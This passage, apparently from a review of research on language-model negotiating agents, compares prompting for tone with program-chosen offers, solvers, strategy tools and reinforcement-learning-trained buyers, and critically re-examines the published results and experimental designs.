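When the players divide a pool of goods, X is easy to count. If the pool holds c₁ items of one kind, one player can take any number from 0 to c₁, and the other gets the rest. With c₂ items of a second kind, and so on, there are (c₁ + 1)(c₂ + 1)… possible splits. Three items each of three kinds give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. If Bob has one apple and two bananas and Suzy has six kiwis, there are 2 × 3 × 7 = 42 ways to divide the fruit, including the one in which they trade nothing. Similarly, six contract terms with five options each allow 5⁶ = 15,625 contracts. The meeting game in Gemp and colleagues' work has a much shorter list of options, the weekdays.

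Hagan uses a reduced version of "Deal or No Deal", a game in which two players divide items that they value differently. His version has two kinds of item, and an offer is a pair of whole numbers giving how many of each kind the proposer would keep. The two numbers can add up to at most 4. The second number can therefore take five values when the first is 0, four when it is 1, and so on, which makes 15 possible offers. "Agree" is the sixteenth move. Players reject an offer by making a counteroffer, so there is no separate move for rejection.

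The program removes any offer that the current pool can't cover. One of Hagan's pools has a single item of each kind, A and B, which leaves four offers. The first player values A at 3 and B at 2, while the second values A at 5 and B at 0.

| First player keeps | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 5 |
| A | 3 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 5 |
| A and B | 5 | 0 |

Keeping B is better for the first player than keeping nothing, and it leaves the second player no worse off. Keeping both is likewise better than keeping only A. Anyone who knows both players' values can rule out half of the list, but each player knows only their own.

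The order of offers also affects who gains. When Hagan solved the game with limits of two, three and four offers, the first player did better with two, the second with three, and the payoffs were about even with four. He explains that whoever makes the last offer that the other can still accept captures most of the surplus. This fits the games with two and three offers but not the one with four, where the first player again makes the last such offer but the payoffs are about even.

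A long list of offers makes the game tree large. With 64 splits and four messages, the last of which can only accept or reject, there are 64 + 64² + 2 × 64³ = 528,448 possible endings, compared with 256 sequences of four tones. But the tree needs no language model, because each payoff is a short sum. The model has to write only the few messages that the players actually send. This approach assumes that the other side responds to the terms and ignores their wording.

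### From whole dialogues to separate moves

Researchers first tried training models to choose and word offers together, and later began to separate the two. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues collected 5,808 dialogues in which pairs of people divided books, hats and balls. The whole pool was worth 10 points to each person. The researchers trained a neural network to continue these dialogues word by word. It had no list of moves to choose from, and its offers were part of the text it produced.

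The network wrote fluently but compromised too readily, so the researchers tried two remedies. The first was reinforcement learning, in which the model practised against a fixed copy of the original network and a formula raised the probability of whatever earned a high score. The second was to look ahead with "rollouts". The program drafted ten candidates for each message, simulated five continuations of the dialogue for each candidate, and sent the one with the best average score.

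These are the results, with failed negotiations counted as 0:

| Agent | Points against the imitation network (agent, opponent) | Deals | Points against people (agent, person) | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4, 5.5 | 88% | 4.7, 5.8 | 77% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1, 4.2 | 90% | 4.3, 5.0 | 67% |
| Rollouts | 7.3, 5.1 | 93% | 5.2, 5.4 | 72% |
| Both | 8.3, 4.2 | 94% | 4.6, 4.2 | 57% |

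Against the imitation network, each remedy raised both the score and the number of deals. Against people, however, the agent with both remedies failed to reach a deal in 43% of negotiations, and its average score was slightly lower than plain imitation's. Reinforcement learning scored lower than imitation against people when failed negotiations are counted. Lewis and colleagues' claim that it beat imitation holds only for completed deals, where it scored 6.4 points to imitation's 6.2.

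When both copies of the network learned at once, their messages also drifted away from human English, so the researchers kept one copy fixed and added more imitation training after every four updates. Scoring a negotiation by its outcome changes the probability of every word the agent used, including words that did not affect the outcome.

He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, avoided this by giving the two jobs to different parts of the program. Their agents haggled over second-hand goods from the website Craigslist, and each turn had three steps:

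1. A parser reduces the other side's message to a short code. "Can you lower the price some? How about 150?" becomes propose(150).
2. A manager reads the codes so far and picks the next one, such as counter(245).
3. A generator finds a suitable sentence in a collection of human dialogues and fills in the price.

The manager chooses one of fewer than ten types of move, along with a rounded price. On a buyer's price scale, 0 is the listing price and 1 is the buyer's target. For a television listed at $275 with a target of $192, an offer of $225 is 0.60 and an offer of $150 is 1.51. Rounding to two decimals makes each step on the scale about 83 cents.

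Because the manager never handles words, reinforcement learning can change the agent's strategy without damaging its English. He et al. trained separate managers to get a good price, to divide the gain evenly, or to keep the conversation going. They could also replace some of the manager's decisions with a rule. For instance, the manager could decide when to propose a price, while the rule always set that price halfway between the two sides' current offers. In tests with people, agents that learned over codes negotiated better than those that learned over words, even when both were trained only by imitation, and their messages were more varied.

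An offer prompt keeps the second step and uses a modern language model for the third. The model can write a new sentence for any offer, so the method no longer needs a collection of old sentences.

### Three ways to choose the next offer

The simplest modern design is OG-Narrator, which Xia and colleagues introduced in 2024 for buyers haggling over Amazon products. A program sets the buyer's first offer at 50% of its budget and raises it in equal steps to 100%. The language model only puts each price into words. With a budget of $56 and eight offers, the offers start at $28 and rise by $4 each time. A seller whose cost is $30 could profitably accept the second offer, $32.

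The natural baseline is the same model setting its own prices. A buyer following a rising schedule should close more deals than one that stalls or leaves early, because its offers eventually reach any price it can afford. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) agree that such systems improve task success, but object that the model no longer makes the bargaining decisions. The schedule also ignores the seller's replies, so a seller who recognised it could wait for the last offer and take the entire budget. The buyer can never pay less than half of its budget, even if the seller would have accepted less. Schedules also matter less now that leading models close nearly every profitable deal without them.

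Kwon, Hae and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRA*, base each offer on the other side's behaviour. Their agent divides three units each of food, water and firewood with a fellow camper, so it has 64 possible splits. It works as follows:

1. The agent asks what its partner wants and estimates the partner's values.
2. It checks whether the partner's latest offer is fair, and whether the partner is asking for more or less than before.
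3. A language model sets two numbers: λ, the weight on self-interest, and a cap on the agent's own score. A solver then finds the split that maximizes (own score) + (1 − λ) × (partner's score) without exceeding the cap. The solver uses linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a weighted sum under limits.
4. The program repeats the third step with nearby values of λ and lower caps, and keeps the best few splits.
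5. The language model rates these for how likely the partner is to accept them and how well they fit a negotiating tactic. The split with the highest combined rating becomes the offer.

Suppose the agent values food at 3, water at 4 and firewood at 5, its partner values them at 5, 4 and 3, and the cap is 30. When the partner is getting greedier, λ averages about 0.9, and the best split gives the partner two units of food and the agent everything else. The agent scores 30 and the partner 10. When the partner is becoming more generous, λ averages about 0.3, and the best split gives the partner all the food, for scores of 27 and 15. The agent gives away food first because it values food least and its partner values food most.

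The baseline is the same agent without this way of choosing offers. Both agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and played 100 negotiations against an ordinary partner.

| Agent | Own points per deal | Walk-aways | Own average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ASTRA | 20.75 | 4% | 20.12 | 16.36 |
| With ASTRA | 24.31 | 16% | 21.22 | 12.98 |

The optimized offers gain the agent 3.6 points per completed deal. When the averages include failed talks, the agent gains only 1.1 points and the partner loses 3.4, so their combined total falls from 36.5 to 34.2. The published averages are consistent with a walk-away being worth 5 points to each side. In these games, the optimized offers mainly moved points from the partner to the agent, and the extra failed talks reduced the total.

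The failures come from a rule that makes the agent leave if its partner concedes nothing for three turns. Against a partner prompted to be greedy, it walked away 85% of the time and averaged only 7.9 points, though the deals it did reach were worth 24.3. Kwon and colleagues describe these exits as strategic, but each negotiation stands alone, so leaving could not build a reputation for toughness that would justify the lower score.

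In a third design, a language model chooses the strategy and a tool does the calculations. *Strategic Tool Enhanced AI Agent for Multi-Issue Negotiation* (Kitashima, Higa and Fujita, AAAI 2026) presents an agent for the contract with 15,625 possible versions. Every turn, the agent must call a tool and name one of five strategies. The tool returns an offer or a response, so the agent doesn't search the possible versions itself. Three strategies concede over time: one mostly near the deadline, one at a steady rate and one early. The other two reciprocate the opponent's recent concessions. The model sees the tool's result before deciding on its move.

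The baseline was the same model, OpenAI's o4-mini, without the tool. Each version played ten negotiations against each of nine programmed opponents. With the tool, the model's average payoff rose from 0.542 to 0.628 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it reached a deal every time. About three quarters of the improvement came from negotiations with three opponents, and against one opponent the payoff fell slightly. The tool also made the model more consistent. Kitashima and colleagues attribute the gain to fewer negotiations in which the model gave in too early or refused to make concessions.

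Even with the tool, GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.422, well below o4-mini without it, so the tool does not replace a capable model. Choosing among five strategies still takes judgement, and GPT-4.1 mini seems to have chosen badly or misused the tool's advice.

### Why a list of offers should help

One reason to restrict offers to a list is that the list can exclude impossible deals. *Toward a Better Understanding of the Emotional Dynamics of Negotiation with Large Language Models* (Lin, Hale and Gratch, 2023) compares two agents built on GPT-4. The first received the rules of the game and negotiated freely. At one point it proposed that each side take two crates of records, although there were only three. In the second, a program chose the offer and GPT-4 only rephrased it, which ruled out such offers. The comparison rests on a few sample conversations. Newer models propose impossible deals less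 often, but restricting offers to a list prevents them with any model.

A program also controls how fast the agent concedes. OG-Narrator's schedule, for example, can't lower the buyer's offer from one turn to the next. By contrast, in one transcript from *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026), a GPT-4o-mini buyer offered $480 for a camera, dropped to $475 and then $450, then returned to $480 and bought it. The lower offers gained nothing and could have shown the seller that the buyer's stated positions meant little.

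The pace of concessions makes a large difference even among models that never contradict themselves. In the price negotiations run by Bergemann and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 had the highest opening price as a seller, about three times its cost, and then conceded the fastest. It took 77% of the surplus in its deals and closed 96% of the profitable negotiations. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer. It took 24% of the surplus and closed the fewest deals, 86%. These are correlations between five models that differ in many other ways. Still, if the opening price and the pace of concessions explain even part of the gap, a program that chooses a weaker model's prices could give it o3's pattern.

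The third reason is that the experimenter can calculate payoffs exactly, because every offer on the list has a known value to each side. This avoids the errors of using a second model to score the letters. Bergemann and colleagues can also calculate payoffs exactly while letting their agents choose their own offers, because the agents make binding offers through a separate command.

Offer prompts also make the agent's strategy easy to inspect, because anyone can look up which split the solver chose and which values it assumed. Partly for this reason, *ASTRA* also proposes using its system to coach human negotiators.

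### What the list leaves out

The seller of the $275 television answered an offer of $150 by asking for $245 and offering free delivery to a buyer who lived nearby. The buyer then proposed $225 with delivery, and they agreed. He and colleagues' code records these two offers as counter(245) and counter(225), leaving out the delivery. If delivery would cost the seller $10 and is worth $30 to the buyer, including it creates $20 of surplus. An agent that can only propose prices would miss that surplus unless the generator happened to add delivery to its sentence, and then the program would have no record of the promise.

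A longer list of offers can include delivery, but only if the designer thinks of it first. Each yes-or-no extra doubles the number of offers, so ten of them multiply the list by 1,024. Alternatively, the designer can let the model add any extras. Bergemann and colleagues' command for making an offer has a field for side offers, but their payoff formula counts only the price, so giving away or obtaining delivery doesn't change an agent's payoff.

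Rounding causes a milder version of the same problem. Steps of 83 cents hardly matter for a television, but when the buyer's and seller's limits are close together, a list of only three prices could skip every price both would accept.

The more serious limit is that a good offer depends on what the other side wants. ASTRA's solver needs the partner's values, and if the partner gives no clear answer, the agent assumes that their preferences are the opposite of its own. This assumption is correct in the camping example. If the partner had the same values as the agent, the offer of three units of food would be worth 9 points to them instead of the expected 15. The solver would score the offer as generous even though it gave the agent three times as many points as the partner.

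Learning the other side's values from conversation is hard, at least for older models. In tests on transcripts of people bargaining, Lin and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 correctly identified which items a speaker liked or disliked 67% of the time, and that GPT-4 worked out the terms of an offer only 31% of the time. Some of those offers were impossible to decode from the transcripts because the speakers were pointing at objects on a table. The researchers' agent guards against errors by stating how it understands an offer before accepting it. Newer models interpret text far better, but they can't identify a preference that the other side conceals or lies about.

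A list-based agent is also easier to predict. If Suzy knows that Bob's program always concedes one kiwi per turn, she can wait for a better offer. OG-Narrator's fixed schedule carries this risk. A solver can reduce it by choosing among offers at random with calculated probabilities, as CFR does.

### Naming a trade without calculating it

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* tests agents that know the other side's priorities but have to find their own offers. A buyer and a seller negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including the price, the car model, the warranty and the trade-in value. In some conditions, one or both sides receive a ranked list of the other's priorities. Both agents run on Qwen3-235B, an open model from 2025.

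The informed agents understood the lists, and by the middle of the talks they usually named the other side's priorities correctly in their reasoning. But when only the seller had the list, the buyer's payoff rose by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the seller's fell by 0.04. The seller used the list to give the buyer what it wanted and asked for little in return. Final prices also followed the first price mentioned much more closely than how much either side cared about price.

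The *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* researchers then tried a remedy. Before each offer, both agents had to name something they would concede, something they wanted in return, and the exact exchange. This made individual turns look more strategic. The deals did not become more efficient, as measured by their distance from the nearest deal that neither side could improve on without hurting the other:

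| Agents | Distance without trade plan | With trade plan | No deal without trade plan | With trade plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 0.084 | 0.095 | 5% | 5% |
| Informed | 0.053 | 0.058 | 13% | 20% |

The differences in distance are within the margin of error. The researchers stress that informed agents failed to reach a deal more often when they had the plan, but this could be chance too. Each figure comes from 100 negotiations, and the failure rate for uninformed agents without a plan was 5% in this experiment but 13% in another. With DeepSeek-R1 in place of Qwen, the distance for informed agents fell slightly, from 0.074 to 0.066, and failures rose from 11% to 13%. The knowledge helped more than the plan did, since informed agents reached more efficient deals with or without the plan.

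One exchange shows why the plans achieved so little. The buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a trade-in value of $7,000. The seller replied with its own plan, offering to include accessories if the trade-in value went back to $5,000. Each proposal was a sensible trade, but the seller's plan cancelled the trade-in value the buyer had requested and ignored the down payment.

A trade plan is weaker than an offer prompt because it sets only the form of the offer, and the model still decides which terms to exchange and how much to ask. ASTRA's solver compares whole packages and finds the concession where the agent loses least for the benefit it gives the partner. The failure of trade plans is therefore not evidence against offer prompts. If anything, it supports calculating the terms outside the model, since these models had the necessary information and did not use it well. The study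 did not test a solver on the car sales, though, and a solver that chose one package at a time could run into the same collisions.

### Training the model to choose its own offers

The opposite approach is to train the model until it bargains well without outside help. Liu and colleagues did this with a buyer built on Qwen3-30B, a medium-sized open model. It practised on 802 products from the dataset that Xia and colleagues had used, against a seller running on the untrained version of the same model. If the buyer has budget B, the seller has cost C and they agree on price P, the buyer's reward is

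R = (B − P) / |B − C|

The buyer gets a reward of 1 for buying at the seller's cost and 0 for buying at its full budget or making no deal. When the seller's cost is above the buyer's budget, any purchase gives a negative reward, so the buyer learns to leave. Offering more than the budget ends the negotiation with a reward of −1.

During training, the buyer first learned to open with very low offers, and many sellers refused to deal. It then raised its opening offers, and more sellers agreed to deals again. Later it lowered them again, but about 90% of the profitable negotiations still succeeded. For one product, with a budget of $56, the untrained buyer opened at $50 and soon agreed to pay all $56. The trained buyer offered $10, then $25, then $30, which the seller accepted.

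On 128 new products, with four negotiations each, the results were:

| Buyer | Average reward | Deals | Share of surplus in deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 0.01 | 73% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 with high reasoning | 0.40 | 92% | 44% |
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.77 | 92% | 84% |

This is a much larger improvement than ASTRA or the strategy tool produced over their baselines, although the games and models differ. The improvement also held against a stronger opponent. The trained buyer's average reward against a GPT-5.4 seller was 0.41, compared with 0.18 for a GPT-5.4 buyer, even though the trained buyer closed fewer deals (75% versus 91%). Its reward was still 0.12 against a seller told to refuse nearly everything, while the GPT-5.4 buyer's was zero.

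Reinforcement learning doesn't always help. Bergemann and colleagues trained smaller Qwen models first to imitate negotiations by DeepSeek-R1, then with reinforcement learning. After the imitation stage, an 8-billion-parameter buyer's share of the surplus against GPT-4.1 rose from 22% to 41%. A 14-billion-parameter seller also won better terms, but became so demanding that its deal rate fell from 97% to 49%. Reinforcement learning then brought the buyer's share back down to 20% and the seller's deal rate back up to 99%.

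Bergemann and colleagues attribute the lost surplus to their reward. Closing a deal could earn points, whereas walking away never did, and a deal at a loss scored no worse than a sensible refusal. This can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues also gave 0 for a failed negotiation and got a very tough buyer. The two rewards also differed in how much weight they gave to bargaining well. In Bergemann and colleagues' reward, the share of the surplus counted for at most 1 point out of 2.5, and the rest was for using the commands correctly and making consistent offers. The opponents differed too. Liu and colleagues trained their buyer against a weaker seller, which would concede more easily to low offers.

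Liu and colleagues present their result as an alternative to outside offer generators, and it shows that a model can learn to set its own prices well. They think the buyer became more persuasive in the final stage of training, because its low opening offers no longer put sellers off. But their experiments don't separate the effect of its words from the effect of its prices. The trained buyer offered $10, $25 and $30, which are 18%, 45% and 54% of its budget. A program could make offers at the same percentages while an untrained model wrote the messages. If that buyer did as well as the trained one, training would mostly have taught the model a better schedule of offers.

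The trained buyer also needs a list of moves, since it must end each turn with a formal action that names a price, accepts, rejects or quits. Its reward depends only on that action. Training teaches the model to choose the action itself, but takes many practice negotiations. With offer prompts, code makes the choice, so the agent's owner can change the strategy by editing a few lines.

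## Tone and offers compared

No published experiment seems to have tested both tones and offers on the same game against the same baseline. Gemp and colleagues came closest. They solved the scheduling game with days of the week as the moves, and in a separate experiment they used tones in the same game. But for tones they report only which ones the solver favoured, not the gain over "any", so we can't compare that gain with the one for days.

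The solver's gain over "any" was almost the same with days in the scheduling game as with tones in the fruit game. This near tie means little, because the games have different payoffs and private information, and a good move may be worth more in one than in the other.

### An experiment that would settle it

The simplest design has four conditions, all using the same model and the same generated games. The numbers here are invented average payoffs for the steered player.

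| | No tone prompt | Tone prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Model chooses the terms | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Program chooses the terms | 4.0 | 4.1 |

In this example, offer prompts alone add 1.0 and tone prompts alone add 0.6, so offer prompts work better. The table also shows that tone prompts add 0.6 when the model chooses its own terms, but only 0.1 when a program chooses them. Most of the benefit of tone must therefore have come from changes in the model's own offers, and only about 0.1 came from the other side's reaction to the wording.

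For this to work, the program has to decide when to accept and when to leave, as well as what to propose. Otherwise a tone could still change how readily the model walks away, as anger did for the buyers Luca and colleagues tested. The program also has to choose terms by the same rule with or without a tone prompt.

The lists of tones and days should be equally long, because a solver choosing among seven days has more chances than one choosing among four tones to pick an instruction whose letters scored well by chance. A dummy list of seven copies of "any" would measure this error, since a gain the solver reported from it would be false. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) raises the related problem that a message might change behaviour through its strategic content or just by adding text. Testing an irrelevant instruction of the same length would help to separate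 these two effects.

A two-message version of the scheduling game is small enough to solve completely, because even with all 28 pairs of tone and day and two letters for each pair, it has only 56² = 3,136 endings. The number of games needed is a bigger obstacle. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, an experiment needs about 880 games per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.04 between two conditions, compared with the 200 that Gemp and colleagues used. Playing identical games in all four conditions would reduce that number.

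### How often the message shows the instruction

Another way to compare the two lists is by steering fidelity, which is how often a message shows the action its prompt called for. Gemp and colleagues measured it by having a language model read each message and pick the most likely instruction from the list.

| Game and writer | Instructions | Recognized | Chance | Corrected for chance | Messages |
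|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, smaller PaLM 2 | 3 styles | 75% | 33% | 0.63 | 100 |
| Debate, larger PaLM 2 | 3 styles | 47% | 33% | 0.21 | 18,165 |
| Fruit, larger PaLM 2 | 3 tones | 43% | 33% | 0.15 | 843 |
| Meetings, larger PaLM 2 | 7 days | 26% | 14% | 0.14 | 2,148 |

The corrected figure, calculated here, is (recognized − chance) / (1 − chance), so guessing scores 0 and perfect recognition scores 1. By this measure, the model followed tones and days almost equally well, and both poorly, although the raw percentage was higher for tones.

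Accuracy varied widely within each list. The classifier recognized 69% of calm letters and 58% of assertive ones, but only 17% of submissive ones, half the rate expected from random guessing. It recognized Monday 53% of the time and Saturday 12%. Gemp and colleagues suspect that weekend meetings were rare in the model's training data. These figures also depend on any bias in the classifier. If it defaults to "calm" for unclear letters, calm letters will score well and submissive ones badly, whatever the model wrote. The published tables give only the share of correct answers, so this bias can't be ruled out.

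A score above chance shows that the instructions had some recognizable effect. A low score doesn't show whether the writer or the classifier made the mistakes. When the instruction is to propose a particular day, a reader can check whether the message does so. In one case, the model was supposed to propose Wednesday but wrote that it was out of the office that day and suggested Thursday. The steering clearly failed, though the reply might have been sensible if the player's calendar ruled out Wednesday.

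Tones have no such check. Gemp and colleagues print an "assertive" letter containing the line "Can you trade with 1 banana for 1 apple?" as an example of success, and almost the same letter as an example of failure. The debate results are also hard to interpret. The larger model scored much lower than the smaller one, which surprised the researchers. According to their captions, each model recognized its own actions, so the writer and the classifier may both have changed between the two scores.

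Fidelity also doesn't measure how much an instruction affects the deal. An instruction can make a letter obviously submissive without changing the deal, or it can lead the model to ask for one kiwi fewer in a letter that sounds neutral.

### Why low fidelity hides differences

When a model often ignores its instructions, all the instructions produce similar letters, and the solver finds little to choose between them. Suppose a list has n actions, and a message shows the instructed one with probability f and otherwise shows one of the rest at random. Write u(a) and u(b) for the payoffs of messages that really show actions a and b. The payoffs from giving the two instructions then differ by

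(nf − 1) / (n − 1) × (u(a) − u(b))

The fraction equals the corrected figure in the table. It is 0.14 for days and 0.15 in the fruit game, where a tone really worth 1 point more than another would seem worth only 0.15 points more. The small gains that Gemp and colleagues report may therefore understate what a model that followed its instructions could have achieved.

Low fidelity also lowers NashConv, because a player gains little by switching between instructions that produce similar letters. Some of the apparent stability could therefore come from the model's failure to follow instructions. This applies only to the extent that the low fidelity came from the model writing the letters rather than from the classifier, whose mistakes don't affect payoffs.

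The solver scores the letters that the model actually wrote, without assuming that the model follows instructions. Its strategy can therefore be right for that model even if the letters labelled "submissive" aren't submissive. Gemp and colleagues suggest that a model which always followed instructions would produce optimal messages, but this would be true only after solving the game again, because that model's letters would have different payoffs.

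These percentages for PaLM 2 are out of date, but there seems to be no newer measurement of how reliably models follow tone or offer prompts in negotiation. Some related evidence comes from the price negotiations of Zhang and colleagues, where none of the 13 models broke a hard rule, such as its own price limit, in more than 2.1% of 1,800 negotiations, and seven never did. Models this reliable would probably follow "propose Thursday" far more than 26% of the time. A program can also check the proposed day and, if it is wrong, ask the model for a new message.

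The newer evidence on tones is weaker. Long and colleagues tested one emotion at a time in debt negotiations, using 20 scenarios with 20 runs each. Prompting for several of the emotions significantly changed the score that a judge gave each turn, compared with a plain prompt, but the score doesn't show that the messages expressed the named emotion.

An instruction can also appear to fail because it asks for what the model already does. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model, prompts that encouraged either altruism or self-interest before it played simple money games. Another model rated its answers for altruism. The altruistic prompts raised the ratings, but the selfish ones left them about the same as with neither prompt.

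### Carrying a strategy to new games

Gemp and colleagues also used new games to test the small network that imitates their solver. They set up a meta-game in which each player chose between a model steered by the network and the baseline model with "any". At the approximate equilibrium, players chose the steered model about 76% of the time in the fruit game, where the network picked tones, and about 44% of the time in scheduling, where it picked days.

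These percentages are the probabilities of choosing the steered model at equilibrium, not win rates. In the simplest case, let g be what a player gains by switching to the steered model when the other uses the baseline, and let h be what a player gains by switching back to the baseline when the other uses the steered model. If both are positive, each player in the symmetric equilibrium chooses the steered model with probability g / (g + h). A figure of 76% then means that g is about three times h, and 44% means that g is about four fifths of h. The percentages depend only on this ratio, so they don't show how large the gains are. On this reading, a player in scheduling still gained something by switching to the steered model against an unsteered opponent.

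Gemp and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the list of numbers that represents each dialogue for the network. Those numbers may retain the dialogue's tone, which helps in choosing the next tone, but lose the details needed to choose the best day.

Another explanation is that tone advice needs less information than offer advice. If a network ignored its input and always gave the solver's average mix of instructions, its tones might still work reasonably well in every fruit game, but its choice of days would be close to random because each new game has different calendars and values. The baseline model, by contrast, can read its own calendar in the prompt and propose a day that suits it.

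Adding the solver's average mix of tones as a third option could test the two explanations. If it did as well as the network in the fruit game, the network's success there would not depend on reading the dialogue. Either way, the 44% is weak evidence against offer prompts. A program could avoid extracting the seven day values from text by giving them to the network directly, or by calculating the offer from them as the offer generators do.

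### The cheap-talk argument

There is a theoretical reason to expect little from tone prompts. Economists use "cheap talk" for communication that costs nothing, binds nobody and has no direct effect on payoffs. Applied to tone, the argument runs as follows:

1. Payoffs depend only on the terms of the deal.
2. Tone does not fix the terms.
3. A rational counterpart therefore ignores tone, and a tone prompt changes nothing.

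The conclusion doesn't follow even for perfectly rational players. There is always a "babbling equilibrium", in which everyone ignores cheap talk, but there may be others. Crawford and Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can be informative when the players' interests are aligned enough, as *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* recounts. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) adds that cheap talk can help players settle on one of several equilibria.

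How much Suzy can learn from Bob's messages depends on whether their interests align. If both care mainly about meeting on the same day, Bob has no reason to lie when he writes that he will come on Thursday, so Suzy can believe him. But if Bob is selling her a chair and a relaxed tone brings a higher price, he will want to sound relaxed whether or not he is desperate to sell, so Suzy learns nothing from his tone. The argument is therefore strongest where the players divide a fixed surplus.

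Non-binding messages can greatly help language models coordinate when the messages carry proposals. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of models shared a limited supply, with each model submitting an allocation. Under the most competitive conditions, letting the models exchange non-binding messages raised the share of rounds that stayed within the supply from 21.8% to 69.5%, and raised joint efficiency from 18.0% to 63.2%.

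This result concerns the content of messages, so it provides little evidence about tone. But it shows that an offer can be cheap talk too, if the players submit their real decisions separately. In the fruit and scheduling games, an offer matters more because it becomes the deal if the other player accepts it.

### When payoffs depend on more than the terms

Payoffs in the fruit and scheduling games depend only on the terms, but in the debate game a judge scores the arguments themselves, so an appeal to emotion may win where an appeal to logic would not. Tone could still change the measured payoff in the fruit and scheduling games, without changing the terms, if it caused the scoring model to make a mistake.

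Repeated dealings are another exception. A player's manner might affect whether anyone trades with it tomorrow, even when today's payoff depends only on today's terms. Nearly all the experiments on tone and offers use single negotiations, so they don't test this effect.

### Tone and the model's own choices

A tone prompt does not specify terms, but it often affects the terms a model negotiates. Luca and colleagues found that an emotion prompt that mentions no price changed both price paths and the decision to walk away. Sun and Zhang provide more direct evidence that a model's words and choices can change together or separately.

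They steered Qwen 2.5-7B through its activations, the temporary numbers inside the model, in four steps:

1. They collected answers to 50 moral dilemmas, some with prompts that encouraged altruism and some with prompts that discouraged it.
2. They averaged the model's activations for each kind of answer at one of its layers.
3. They subtracted one average from the other to get a direction for altruism, which they call a persona vector.
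4. While the model played new games, they added a multiple of this vector to its activations. A larger multiple means stronger steering.

In the dictator game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give another player. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with the altruism vector at strength 3. The word "utility" appeared in its explanations 0.2 times per answer without steering and almost never at strength 3, where the model wrote more about kindness.

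In other games, steering changed the model's wording more than its choices. In one game, the model decides how much to pay another player whom it has harmed. The altruism ratings of its answers tripled between no steering and strength 5, but the payment rose by only 50%.

In a game about trusting a player who had previously betrayed it, stronger steering with a forgiveness vector made the model sound more forgiving but made its choices less forgiving. It wrote about rebuilding confidence step by step and sent small amounts, around $30, to avoid unnecessary risk. The rating model scored this language as highly forgiving.

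A fidelity classifier that checked only the wording would have counted those answers as successful steering. Tone prompts carry the same risk in negotiation, since a model told to be conciliatory may write warm letters and concede less than before. Sun and Zhang edited activations in a small model instead of giving it a tone prompt, and each of their games was a single decision with no conversation. Their result shows that a model's wording and decisions can diverge in this way, but not how often this happens when a current model negotiates.

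### When the wording varies but the price does not

Whether the other side ignores tone is a separate matter, and testing it requires a counterpart whose wording has no effect on its prices. Zhang and colleagues built one for TERMS-Bench. On each of its turns:

1. A program decides whether to accept, leave or make a counteroffer, and sets the price.
2. The program then draws a sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and a strategic cue (concede, hold or pressure).
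3. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 writes a message that fits the decision, the price and both cues. It cannot change the price.

Four of the six kinds of counterpart form two pairs. Both counterparts in a pair follow the same pricing rules, but one writes messages that reflect its hidden stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive), while the other always sounds neutral and firm. A conciliatory counterpart responds well to firm offers, and an aggressive one punishes rigidity. An ideal negotiator could therefore use the informative messages to earn more, and would never earn less by having them.

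All 13 models earned less when the messages were informative. The loss ranged from 0.009 of the surplus for GPT-5.4 to 0.072 for GPT-5.5 and averaged 0.044. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models overreact, conceding too much to warm messages and responding badly to pressure.

Their own baselines cast doubt on the size of this effect. The three scripted bargainers never read the messages, so tone cannot influence them. Yet by the same comparison, calculated from the published results, they lose about 0.03, 0.04 and 0.00. These gaps must come from the negotiations that the program happened to draw. All the models played those same negotiations, so an unlucky draw could have lowered all 13 scores at once. In a second set of negotiations, based on real Amazon prices, the average loss for 11 models was only about 0.01. Zhang and colleagues say the loss is smaller because a known product price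 gives models something firmer than tone to rely on, but a different draw could also explain it.

Zhang and colleagues got cleaner evidence by removing the messages altogether from GPT-5's negotiations while keeping the counterparts' hidden limits and stances the same. Without messages, GPT-5 earned 0.02 to 0.04 more of the surplus, depending on how much else it knew about the counterpart. The weaker GPT-4o-mini did slightly better with messages. In another test without messages, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 each won 0.04 more of the surplus in completed deals, while their deal rates barely changed. So the other side's words do affect strong models, but they reduce the models' share of the surplus by only a few percentage points.

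The models were also poor at inferring a counterpart's stance. They named it correctly 39% to 46% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing if all three stances were equally common. Under the simulator's published settings, simply treating positive messages as conciliatory, neutral ones as neutral and negative ones as aggressive would be right about 54% of the time, provided GPT-5.2 always expressed the intended sentiment. If it didn't, some of the errors came from its writing rather than the models' inferences. The PaLM 2 fidelity figures have the same ambiguity.

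### Bargaining with words and with numbers alone

*LLM Rationalis?* compares free conversation with bare offers in the sale of a house. The seller will take no less than $225,000 and the buyer will pay no more than $235,000. Each of four OpenAI models bargained with a copy of itself 100 times, and the researchers compared the results with data from people who had played the same game. These are the median prices:

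| Bargainers | Free text | Numbers only |
|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | $228,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $226,000 |

The largest difference is $500, or 5% of the range between the two limits. This fits the supply-chain experiments in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, where agents that exchanged only numbers still agreed 96.4% of the time. Five of the models, including GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max, showed no detectable change in how they divided the surplus.

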